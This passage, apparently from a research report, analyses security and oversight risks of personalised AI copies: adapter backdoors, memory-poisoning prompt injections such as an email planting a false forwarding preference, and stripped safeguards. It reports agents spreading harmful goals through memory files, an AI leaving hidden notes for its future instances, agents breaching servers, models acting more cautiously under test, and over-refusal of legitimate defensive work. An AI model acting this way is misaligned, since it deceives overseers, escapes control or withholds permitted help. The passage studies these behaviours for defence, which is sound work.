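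The limit *S* is also hard to choose. *FTA* (2023), which introduces a stealthier backdoor, found that clipping weakened earlier attacks on three collections of images but failed on a fourth, of handwritten characters. After ten rounds, honest updates had a length of about 1.2 on that collection and 0.3 on one of the others, so a limit high enough for honest updates to the handwriting model also allowed large malicious ones. The new attack also needed much smaller changes, which looked more like honest ones. Clipping may also be unfair to unusual members. The only Finnish translator in the cooperative would probably send longer updates than her colleagues, and the server would shrink hers the most.

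Clipping does not filter out a fault that many honest copies share. If 60 of the 100 copies have learned to flatter their owners, the updates from those copies can stay well within the limit and still make the shared model more prone to flattery.

### What an update reveals

The server has to see updates to clip them, and an update can reveal what a person wrote. McMahan and colleagues warned that in a simple model that just counts words, the changed weights reveal exactly which words the user has typed.

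A model that predicts the next word can reveal a user's words in a similar way. In such a model, each word in the vocabulary has a weight that makes it more or less likely in general. When the user types a word, training raises that word's weight. Each time she types a different word, training lowers the weight in proportion to the probability the model had given the word. Suppose the model gives "arbitration" a probability of 0.001 at each of 100 positions in a message. The changes to its weight add up to about −0.1, in units of the training step, if the user never typed the word, and to +0.9 if she typed it once. Anyone who sees the update can therefore tell from the sign of the change whether she typed it.

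In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the next-word model of Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones. They recovered with high accuracy the words a user had typed, and could largely reconstruct the sentences. Neither splitting the data into small batches nor adding noise on the phone prevented this. Most adapters don't change the vocabulary weights, which removes the simplest clue, but the rest of the update still comes from the user's mail.

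The clues become harder to read when the server sees only the sum of many updates. A technique called secure aggregation ensures that this is all it sees. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three members want to send 3, 5 and −2. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share 17, and the second and third share 25. They send

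3 + 40 + 17 = 60

5 − 40 + 25 = −10

−2 − 17 − 25 = −44

These numbers reveal nothing to the server about any one member, but they add up to 6, the same as 3 + 5 − 2. Real systems do this for every weight and must handle phones that disconnect halfway through.

This protection also shields an attacker. If the third member sends a poisoned change of −100 instead of −2, the server receives −142, which looks just as random as −44. The server can't calculate the length of an update it can't see, so each device has to clip its own, and an attacker will alter the software to skip that step. The server can still test the combined model, but if the test finds a fault, nobody can tell which member caused it.

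Two methods allow some checking of updates while keeping them private. A device can attach a cryptographic proof that its update is short enough, without revealing the update, but this takes extra computation. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that runs only approved code, could instead clip each update in private and release only the sum. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, think such hardware may become more important as Google adds generative AI features. Both methods check only the properties someone chose to test, such as an update's length, so a stealthy backdoor could still pass.

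### Differential privacy, and what it costs

Even if nobody sees a single update, the finished model may have memorised something. Differential privacy limits this by comparing two training runs that are identical except that one leaves out a particular user. No result may be much more likely in one run than in the other:

*P*(result with her data) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(result without her data) + δ

The same must hold with the two runs swapped. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The usual method is to clip each user's change to length at most *S* and add enough random noise to the sum to hide any one person's contribution.

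The guarantee covers only what a single user adds. If five members' emails all mention that an agency pays 20% more for weekend work, leaving out any one member's emails would change the model little, so it can learn the rate without breaking the guarantee.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, report that Google used this method to train and release more than 20 language models for Gboard. By then, all of Gboard's neural models for next-word prediction had a differential privacy guarantee, and Google had decided to require one for every later release. The standard analysis assumes that the server picks users at random, but phones are available only when their owners leave them charging. Xu and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that doesn't need this assumption and set a rule for when a phone may take part. Starting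 from a model trained on public text also helped keep the models useful.

Xu and colleagues state their guarantees in terms of ρ, which among other things limits the KL divergence between the results with and without a user to ρ nats. Their values of ρ lie between 0.2 and 2. The standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × log(1/δ))

With δ at one in a million, ε is about 3.5 at the stronger end and 12.5 at the weaker. The stronger guarantee would formally permit a result to be about 33 times (*e*^3.5) as likely with somebody's data as without it, and the weaker about 270,000 times (*e*^12.5). These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less, but "differentially private" can still describe very different levels of protection.

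How much the noise interferes with learning depends mainly on the number of users. For one round at ρ = 0.2, the noise on each weight needs a standard deviation of about 1.6*S*. Adding that much noise to each of an adapter's 4.2 million values gives the noise a total length of about 3,200*S*. If all 100 members of a cooperative wanted exactly the same change, their updates would add up to at most 100*S*, so the noise would be 32 times as long as the combined update. With a million users, the combined update could be 300 times as long as the noise. Noise in random directions does less harm than its length suggests, but each further round a member joins uses up more of her privacy or requires more noise. This method is practical for a keyboard with a huge number of users but probably not for a small cooperative, at least with an adapter of that size.

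The same arithmetic may explain why noise added on the phone did so little against Suliman and Leith's attack. When a phone adds its own noise, that noise alone has to hide the phone's update, and enough noise to hide it would also obscure what the phone had learned.

Google's guarantee doesn't fully protect against that attack. It applies to the trained model, whereas Suliman and Leith read the updates used to train it. Secure aggregation protects against this, but Xu and colleagues mention it for only two of their models. For the others, users evidently had to trust Google's server not to examine their updates. Gboard is still good evidence that federated learning with formal privacy guarantees works in a product. But its models only suggest the next few words, and a model that writes whole emails has many more ways to pass on a bad habit.

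### Exchange without a server

Copies can also exchange updates directly. In *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2021), each device trains for several steps, then averages its weights several times with its neighbours' weights in a network. More averaging makes the copies more alike but requires more communication.

What one copy learns can spread quickly this way. Suppose four identical copies form a ring, and one of them then raises a weight by 1. In each exchange, every copy replaces its value for that weight with the average of its own value and its two neighbours'. After the first exchange, the weight is up by 0.33 in the source copy and its two neighbours, and unchanged in the copy opposite. After the second, it is up by 0.22 in the opposite copy, which never communicated directly with the source. The increase eventually settles at 0.25 in all four.

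A backdoor would spread the same way. No server would clip the update carrying it or test a combined model, so each copy would have to inspect what its neighbours send. MLSysBook's *On-Device Learning*, a textbook chapter, notes that devices that adapt separately have no central point for measuring performance.

Users can also swap adapter files, as some methods in an earlier section do when they build a newcomer's adapter from other people's. The next section covers the risk that such a file is malicious.

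Copies may even pass on traits through ordinary text. In subliminal learning, one model writes training data for another, and the second picks up the first one's preferences even though the data looks innocuous. A filter for suspicious content would therefore have nothing to remove. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this with models that preferred a particular animal and paraphrased unrelated sentences. Training on paraphrases from a model that preferred dolphins raised the other model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. The preference still rose by 18.1 points when the sentences contradicted it.

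*Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that the effect doesn't occur reliably for every bias, model and training method. The evidence so far comes from pairs of models of the same kind, and results for pairs of different kinds are mixed. But the cooperative's copies are all of the same kind, because they can only be averaged if they share a common core. If the translator's copy wrote practice emails to train a new colleague's copy, it might pass on more than the way she writes to agencies.

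The simplest way for copies to exchange what they have learned is through a text file that several of them can read and add to. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can split a job among several agents that share one file of notes. A new entry affects all the agents reading the file at once, without being diluted by averaging.

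### Would influence-seeking values spread most easily?

Safety researcher Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that shared memory may favour dangerous values. Most of what a copy comes to value gives it no reason to influence other copies. For example, a copy that prefers short sentences can satisfy that preference in the email it is writing. But if a copy in some unusual context comes to care about an outcome months away, it has a reason to leave other copies a note that makes them care too, because they will affect that outcome. Such values would therefore become more common over time, even if they were very rare at first. Many of them are dangerous because they also give a copy reasons to seek power and avoid correction.

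Mallen illustrated this with an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about it, but occasionally it writes a note for later instances in a memory that people can't read. The notes accumulate until the concern is strong enough to motivate secretly tampering with the training data of future models. Tests before release would have found nothing, because the concern hardly existed then. Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example.

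On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a critic of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argued that training selects among a model's tendencies much more intensely than note-taking does. The critic therefore thought a few months of shared notes were unlikely to produce a power-seeking model if training hadn't, and expected copies to spread the faults they already have, such as careless work and reward hacking. Mallen's side replied that training tasks vanish when they end, whereas real projects continue, so a copy at work has more reason to think about its successors. The critic's forecast seems more likely for personal assistants with text memories, which could spread faults such as rash promises of next-day delivery.

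Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) have since tested parts of the argument in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, using pairs of sessions connected only by a memory file. In the first session, the system prompt gave an agent a harmful or unwanted goal that it couldn't yet act on, because it lacked a tool, a permission or an opportunity. The second session had a normal system prompt and an unrelated task. In one scenario, an agent at a bank's fraud desk had a file showing that a flagged customer was innocent and had merely moved. Gemini 3.1 Pro froze the customer's account in seven of eight runs after a first session with a misaligned prompt, and in none of the control runs.

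Across ten models and 20 scenarios, the second agent acted on the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt had stated it, and in 18% when the prompt described only the agent's values and habits. Goals also passed between different models, sometimes from a weaker one to a stronger one. In eight tests where unrelated notes piled up, five goals remained almost fully effective after 100 further sessions. The three that faded were the most harmful, and in one of those cases a later agent had added a note to the memory warning that the entry was malicious.

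Das and colleagues used an automated search to find the most effective prompts, so these rates don't indicate how often this would happen on its own. They do show that a copy with a goal can recruit a copy without one, which Mallen's argument depends on. Influence-seeking and harmless goals never competed for the same memory, so the results don't establish that influence-seeking goals would prevail.

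*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. The experimenters put six agents to work on a programming project and prompted one of them to hold a belief and spread it. They used an evolutionary search to make the wording as contagious as possible, and counted an agent as infected if it advocated the belief in its own memory file. Harmless beliefs, such as devotion to whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs also spread poorly when the first agent could reach the others only through an intermediary, and a short warning in the system prompt prevented almost all infections.

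In Das and colleagues' experiment, too, the more plainly harmful goals succeeded less often than the merely undesirable ones (48% of runs versus 68%). A desire for influence gives a copy a motive to spread its values, but current models' safety training makes other copies less willing to accept them. A copy may be easier to persuade if personal training has weakened its safety training, but none of these experiments included such copies.

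A few related cases come from outside these experiments. Das and colleagues cite an early version of Claude that left hidden notes for future instances of itself. They also describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in separate test runs turned a software registry into a message board, where later agents read and built on earlier ones' notes. These agents were trying to solve their current tasks, so they were not spreading a long-term value, but they did create a channel that nobody had intended. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mentions "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopted and that persuaded users to post prompts other people could use to bring up the same character. This case is the closest to Mallen's prediction, although it relied on people to pass on the prompts.

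Copies can also become misaligned together even when none of them acts to gain influence. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated populations of individually well-aligned models and found that conformity alone could push them into persistent misaligned states. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, report that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that the effect doesn't grow steadily with the number of agents. A bias that is absent in a test with ten copies might therefore appear with a thousand.

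In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) study another route, in which seemingly unrelated words in a message shift the next agent's preferences. A warning against persuasion might not help much there, because the message contains no open persuasion.

One countermeasure Mallen suggests is dividing the memory into several independent stores. Whether a value spreads depends on how many copies read each note and how many of those adopt the value and write notes of their own. If 20 copies read each note and 8% adopt the value, each copy with the value passes it to 1.6 others on average, and it spreads. If the developer splits the memory so that only 10 copies read each note, the average falls to 0.8, and the value dies out. Useful lessons would also spread more slowly.

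Giving each copy its own memory may not be enough if the copies also work on the same files. When Das and colleagues removed their agents' memory tool, the agents wrote the goal into ordinary project files in 74% of sessions. Later agents often didn't open those files, but they still acted on the goal in 11% of runs, compared with 71% for the same scenarios and models with the memory tool.

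## How can a personal copy be tampered with or misused?

Outsiders may attack a personal copy to harm its owner, or an owner may remove the copy's safeguards to harm other people. Misuse by the owner is harder to defend against, because the owner controls the copy and doesn't want the defence to work.

### Adapters with hidden behaviour

The translator could save weeks of training by downloading an adapter someone else trained on legal correspondence. Public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and Lelle (2026) reports in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that people often use them after no more than a quick check. A downloaded adapter can contain a backdoor, like the ones attackers plant in federated learning, that activates when a particular phrase, called the trigger, appears in the input.

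Lelle tested this with adapters that sort incoming prompts into hostile and harmless ones, a job that a security-minded developer might well give a downloaded adapter. After he added 25 tampered examples to the 546 honest ones in the training data, the adapter classified every hostile prompt containing the trigger as harmless. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as without the tampering. Ten tampered examples had no effect on this model, which has 1.5 billion weights. A model with seven billion weights was easier to corrupt, and the attack succeeded 58% of the time with five tampered examples.

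A test of ordinary performance can't find such a backdoor, and a digital signature helps only partly. The signature proves who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, which is enough for a core from a developer the user trusts. But an attacker who publishes an adapter can sign it too, so a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor.

Somebody therefore has to examine the adapter itself. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, do this without running the model. The change that a rank-16 adapter makes to a matrix can be split into 16 independent directions with strengths *σ*₁ to *σ*₁₆, from strongest to weakest. One of their measures is the share of the strongest direction,

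*σ*₁ / (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + … + *σ*₁₆)

which is 1/16, or about 6%, if all the directions are equally strong. A backdoor is often a simple rule that links one trigger to one response, so it tends to concentrate the change in few directions and raise this share. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined five such measures for each of four matrices and trained a classifier on 500 adapters per model family. On 100 new adapters for each of three families, half of them poisoned, it made no mistakes.

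That result is not conclusive. Each test included only 50 harmless adapters, so a detector that wrongly flags up to 6% of harmless adapters could still have had a perfect score. At that rate, it would raise 6,000 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless adapters. The test also assumed that attackers don't try to evade the detector. Lelle's own measure of the weights separated good adapters from bad ones perfectly on the smaller model but did little better than chance on the larger one.

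His other test carried over better. It puts many unusual phrases in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the adapter's answers change. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. *LoRAScan* (2026) defends the model while the adapter is in use. It monitors the few numbers that the matrix *A* extracts from its input, at about 5% of the places where the adapter acts, and rejects any input that makes them spike.

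The translator avoids most of this risk if she trains her own adapter on a core she has verified. Methods that build a new user's adapter from other people's adapters bring the risk back, because the new user would have to trust adapters she has never seen.

### Hostile text that a copy keeps

An attacker may not need to supply a file. In a prompt injection, he hides instructions in an email, document or web page for somebody's assistant to read. If the model is frozen and has no memory, the damage normally ends with the session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user wants her invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the claim as a preference and leak every later invoice, long after the email has gone. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems,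 and all were susceptible.

For such an attack to work, the assistant has to store the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each step on six models, using an automated search to find persuasive wording. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored false preferences in 99.8% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. For later requests on the same subject, the software retrieved the memory at least 90% of the time, and the models then acted on it in 42–89% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of goal. The software seldom retrieved the memory for requests on unrelated subjects.

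The user may not notice the tampering. In one example from *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an imported note tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient of expense payments. Somebody removes the note, but in a later session the agent writes a complete expense summary that names the wrong company. Among runs in which the agent had kept such a rule, 56% ended with the attacker's choice in a finished piece of work and no sign of trouble in the record of the agent's actions.

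Wang and colleagues made storage fairly easy, because the first task asked the agent to adopt a working convention. Their main tests also used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer current. Their results still show that forgetting isn't a reliable defence. In a separate test with GPT-5, the share of stored rules the agent followed fell only from 70% to 60% after four unrelated sessions.

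Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, found more resistance in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, programming agents that keep their standing instructions in text files. They could not easily get outside text to make an agent rewrite those files. The agents apparently treat these files as more privileged than other text. The difference from Pulipaka and colleagues' results is plausible, since a chat assistant's memory is meant to collect facts about the user from whatever she is working on. But hostile instructions already in the files could influence the agent in that session and in later ones. People also copy instruction files from public repositories, so the translator could import a hidden rule in a text file, just as she could in an adapter.

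Learning gives an injected instruction more ways to survive. Yang and colleagues distinguish the original poisoned memory from copies that arise later. An agent that follows a planted rule may record what it did, and the new entry then also contains the rule, so deleting the original entry no longer removes the rule.

If a copy trains its weights on its own work, a planted note could affect its output even after the note is deleted. Suppose a note makes the translator's assistant put the wrong payment details on her invoices, and she approves the drafts without checking them. The next night's training would treat those drafts as good examples and train the adapter to repeat the details. Deleting the note would not undo that training. None of these experiments trained weights on poisoned memories, so nobody knows how often this would happen, but each step occurs in existing systems.

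### Keeping hostile text out

The simplest defence is to instruct the model not to save memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues optimised the wording of such an instruction, which cut the rate of false memories about preferences to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Kimi K2.6 it cut the rate from 95% to 6.2%, but the rate rose back to 64.6% when they adapted the attack to the defence. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory. Scanning documents before the assistant reads them looks more promising. The best scanner Pulipaka and colleagues tried scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the hostile passages.

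A memory store can also record where each entry came from. Wang and colleagues stress that a source allowed to supply information should not automatically be allowed to set rules. An assistant that followed this principle could take an amount from a supplier's invoice but would ignore a sentence in it about whom to pay in future, because only the translator's own instructions would count as rules.

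Provenance is easier to enforce for training. A program like Panza learns from the mail its user has sent, so text from strangers mostly stays out of the weights if the program strips quoted messages from her replies. She could also quarantine new material for a week before training on it. That would leave time for her to notice a wrong payment and for her scanner to be updated, but the copy would always be a week behind.

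### Theft of an adapter

Training on a user's text makes the model more likely to produce that text, and the model can become more likely to produce a rare string, such as an account number, only by memorising it. A thief who obtains the translator's adapter can load it onto the same open-weight core, enter the beginnings of sentences and see how the model completes them. If he suspects that she wrote a particular sentence, he can also check whether it is much more probable with the adapter than with the core alone.

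The adapter's small size doesn't protect the emails it was trained on, because it is still large enough to hold them. A hundred emails of 500 tokens each come to about 200 kilobytes of text, and the 8.4 MB adapter from the earlier example is 42 times that size. This doesn't mean that the adapter stores the emails word for word.

How much an adapter memorises depends on how it is built. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation increased with the adapter's rank and then levelled off. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) compared adapters with full fine-tuning and described LoRA as potentially good for privacy, so losing an adapter is probably safer than losing a fully retrained copy. But it also noted that attackers can still extract text from models fine-tuned on limited data, which would include a model fine-tuned on one person's mailbox.

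Encryption is the most useful defence. If the key stays in a secure chip on the translator's phone or laptop, a thief who copies the adapter file can't use it. Encryption won't stop malicious software that runs while the device is unlocked, because the adapter has to be decrypted for the model to use it.

She could also remove names and numbers from her mail before training, but according to *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), attackers can reconstruct removed details from the surrounding text with high accuracy. Differential privacy would give a guarantee, but in a mailbox of 100 emails, enough noise to hide any one email would also hide most of what the copy should learn, the same problem as in a cooperative of 100 members.

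It may be better to keep rates and account details in an encrypted file instead of the weights, and have the software delete each entry on its expiry date. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends such expiry rules for agents that learn.

### When the owner removes the safeguards

None of these defences helps if the owner is the attacker, because she holds the keys and decides what the copy learns. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report from May, describes tests that removed open models' safeguards within minutes.

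A company that runs a closed model can also respond when people misuse it. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that misused Claude, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Nobody can do this for a copy on someone's own computer, because nobody else sees how the owner uses it.

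People also have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they misclassified its work as an attack, so it used open-weight models instead. A defence that prevented every change to a model's behaviour would block such uses, and personalisation too, so researchers have concentrated on the narrower goal of keeping knowledge of a few very dangerous subjects out of a model, whatever its owner does to it.

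Safety training can't achieve this because it mostly leaves the knowledge in place. A model that refuses to discuss a subject still has what it learned about it in pre-training, and further training on a few examples can bring that out again.

Tamper-resistant training tries to suppress the knowledge more deeply. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a model so that text on a dangerous subject no longer produces the usual hidden states, which scrambles its processing. Latent adversarial training disturbs the hidden states during training to bring out unwanted knowledge, and teaches the model to withhold it even then. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests of these and similar methods and reports that at most several hundred steps of further training could consistently undo them. Some methods also made the models less fluent.

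In the same paper, ordinary training on Wikipedia articles, with no dangerous content, quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. This result matters more for personal copies than the previous one, because a translator who trains a copy only to get better drafts might remove the protection without knowing it was there.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

O'Brien and colleagues instead kept dangerous text out of the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To find documents related to biological weapons, a program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a long list. The strict version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of the pre-training set. A milder version used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore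 many of the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about related but harmless biology, which were used to measure knowledge of the filtered subject, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on the kind of biology text the filter had removed, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the knowledge.

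No ordinary user will reach 300 million tokens by accident. At ten emails of 500 tokens a day, the translator would need about 164 years. A determined owner might reach it deliberately, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms. They think the main obstacle would be getting good training data, since the dataset and questions they used, which cover only harmless related knowledge, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

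Filtering keeps certain documents out of a model's training, but the model can still learn from them if its owner supplies them later. She can do this without changing the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied relevant text. Also teaching the models false information about the subject didn't help, and often increased their scores.

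Filtering training data becomes less effective as personal learning improves. Patel and others hope for models that learn a profession from a few examples, and a copy with that ability could presumably learn a subject that was filtered out just as quickly. Developers could make a core model that resists learning biology, but it would be of little use to a translator of medical texts.

Filtering also protects only against harms that require the removed knowledge, a small part of what can go wrong with a personal copy. A model needs no rare facts to be rude, flatter a user or agree to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other researchers' experiments in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies.

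### One breach or many

An attacker who corrupts one personal copy reaches far fewer people than one who corrupts a shared model, as long as the copies don't exchange updates. This doesn't mean separate copies lead to fewer victims overall.

If breaches are independent, giving each person a separate copy of a model virtually rules out a breach that affects everyone at once, but makes a smaller loss nearly certain. Suppose a million people use a shared model, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone breaches it. That averages 10,000 victims a year, with none in most years and a million in a bad one. If each person instead has a separate copy with the same 1% chance, the average is still 10,000, but almost every year will have between 9,700 and 10,300 victims.

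The chances are unlikely to be equal. The translator often postpones updates on her laptop and doesn't have a security team, as a large company does. If each personal copy had a 5% yearly risk like hers, separate copies would produce 50,000 victims a year, five times as many as the shared model. But a shared model is a much more valuable target and attracts more capable attackers. Hosted adapters fall between the two. A thief who broke into the provider's storage could take a million of them at once, unless the provider encrypted each with a different key.

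The calculation also assumes that breaches are independent, but many would not be. If every copy uses the same core and memory software, one flaw affects all of them. Pulipaka and colleagues' attack used a template that worked in many kinds of document and needed no knowledge of the user, so an attacker could send it to a million people as easily as to one. A popular adapter with a backdoor would reach everyone who downloaded it. A core like the fragile ones Bakman and colleagues built could fail in each home after its first night of training.

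As with shared biases, using cores from different developers offers more protection than using different adapters on one core. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant false memories that would change an assistant's later actions, they succeeded in 91.5% of trials with GPT-5.5 and 6.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

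## Who can monitor, correct and answer for the copies?

When a copy stores a false memory or stops refusing dangerous requests, somebody has to notice, repair it and pay for any damage. Developers of a frozen model do much of this work before release, for example by testing whether it will write malware or help with a weapon. Government testers work the same way, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the testers' report stays valid until the developer releases a new version.

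### How a copy outgrows its test report

The Initiative imagines a coding assistant that passes its tests and then keeps learning from customers. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Programmers complain when it refuses requests, and because most of them mean no harm, it learns to comply. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use. After six months, the test report no longer describes the model accurately, even though nobody has attacked it.

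Developers are normally the last to shape a model's behaviour through training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage, and developers lose it when a copy starts learning from its owner. A company that hosts the copy could partly recover it by adding a little safety training after each personal update.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, treat learning copies as part of a wider problem. Most safety rules for advanced AI are based on the computing power and data used to train a model, and on what it can do shortly before release. But people can make a released model more capable by giving it more time to reason, better software or confidential data, and a developer can't test every combination in advance. Learning during use would be another way for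 a model to become more capable after release.

Goemans and colleagues still want developers to test models before release. They note that testers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than seeking the limit of its abilities. For a personal copy, this would mean training the core as an owner might, then testing the result.

### A skill learned in one update

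*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) shows why such a test would be worthwhile. It describes models, developed at MIT, that help to train themselves. Given a new task, the model writes a "self-edit", which may be notes to learn from or a choice of training settings. A program uses the self-edit to train a LoRA adapter, then tests the adapted model. Beforehand, the researchers had each model practise writing self-edits, kept the ones that improved its results, and trained it to write more like them.

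One experiment used ARC puzzles, in which a few pairs of grids illustrate a rule that the model must apply to a new grid. The small model Llama 3.2 1B solved none of the eight test puzzles when it saw the examples only in its prompt. After practising, it wrote five self-edits for each puzzle, and 72.5% of them (29 of 40) led to a correct answer. Without the practice, 20% of its self-edits did.

The researchers had picked puzzles that this model could solve with the best known training settings, so the result is weak evidence about ARC puzzles in general. The result also counts self-edits rather than puzzles, so an October 2026 column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, is slightly wrong to report that the model solved over 70% of the test set.

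In a second experiment, a model with seven billion weights answered questions about short passages it could no longer see. It answered 32.7% correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. When the training also included notes the model had written after practice, it answered 47.0% correctly, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

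None of these skills was dangerous, and the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. But a tester who gave the small model the puzzles before release would have scored it zero. Practice for the second experiment took two rounds of 250 trial updates at 30–45 seconds each, or about four to six hours in total. A rule based only on how much computation went into a model would barely distinguish the model before this practice from the model after it.

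### Hosted, vendor-controlled and open copies

If the translator's adapter is on the provider's servers, the provider can record each update, test the result, restore an earlier version or stop loading the adapter. It can also delay an update until a monitoring program has approved the material. A patient user may still get past these checks by teaching a learning copy harmful material one innocent-looking example at a time, which is harder for a filter to detect than a whole harmful dataset uploaded for fine-tuning. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, warns that continuously monitoring each person's copy could also raise serious privacy concerns.

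A vendor-controlled phone can check a digital signature before loading a model and reject any file the vendor hasn't signed. The vendor can't sign a personal adapter in advance, because the phone makes a new one every night. The vendor could instead approve the training program and have a secure chip in the phone sign whatever adapter that program produces. This would keep out strangers' adapters with hidden backdoors, but the approved program could still train the translator's rash promises of next-day delivery into the adapter.

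The vendor can also send the phone a corrected core, but an adapter trained on the old core may work less well on the new one, as Chen and colleagues' film-tagging adapters did. A safety patch could therefore make the assistant worse until the phone retrains the adapter, which gives owners a reason to postpone the patch.

The developer of an open-weight core cannot recall copies or patch them against their owners' will. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and forums to learn what people have made their models do, but this reveals only what people choose to publish. According to CBS News, searching the model repository Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models with their refusals removed, finds more than 8,000 models. The search does not find copies that never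 leave their owners' laptops.

If the owner runs an open-weight copy on a rented server, the cloud company could in theory monitor it by checking customers' identities, scanning some of their activity for signs of misuse, or looking for unusual amounts of computation. Goemans and colleagues doubt that scanning on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. A copy that drafts emails or gives one person bad advice uses far too little computation to stand out.

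Goemans and colleagues therefore also recommend making society harder to harm. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, so that someone with a model capable in biology still can't easily obtain the material for a weapon. Screening works equally well whichever copy of the model the person used.

### Tools for keeping watch

The table shows what five tools could do for each kind of copy. The entries describe what is technically possible, not what current products do, though some of the tools exist for other software.

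| Tool | Hosted adapter | Adapter on a vendor-controlled device | Open-weight copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version record | Provider keeps it | Device keeps it, and the vendor can make it hard to alter | Owner may keep one |
| Safety test after each update | Provider can block a failed update | Device can restore the previous adapter | Owner can ignore the result |
| Classifier that blocks harmful answers | Provider runs and updates it | Vendor supplies and updates it | Owner can remove it |
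| Expiry date | Provider stops loading the adapter | Device refuses to load the adapter | Owner can remove the check |
| Reports of failures | Provider sees failures directly | Device can send protected reports | Only volunteers report |

**Version records** take up little space. At 8.4 MB per adapter, a year of nightly versions comes to about 3.1 GB, which even a phone could store. A record should also identify the core, the training settings and the data behind each update. If the translator's copy began to misstate her payment details in March, she could then find the last good adapter and the emails that came after it. But a record that detailed would be almost a copy of her mailbox, and she would have to protect it just as carefully.

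**Tests on the device** would take longer, but not very long. Kaplan's test of dispositions, described earlier, needs 790 replies. If each reply has 100 tokens, a phone that generates 52 tokens a second would need about 25 minutes. With 256 tokens of reasoning before each reply, it would need an hour and a half, plus time for a second model to judge the answers. The phone must switch off learning during the test, or the copy may learn to pass tests instead of to behave well.

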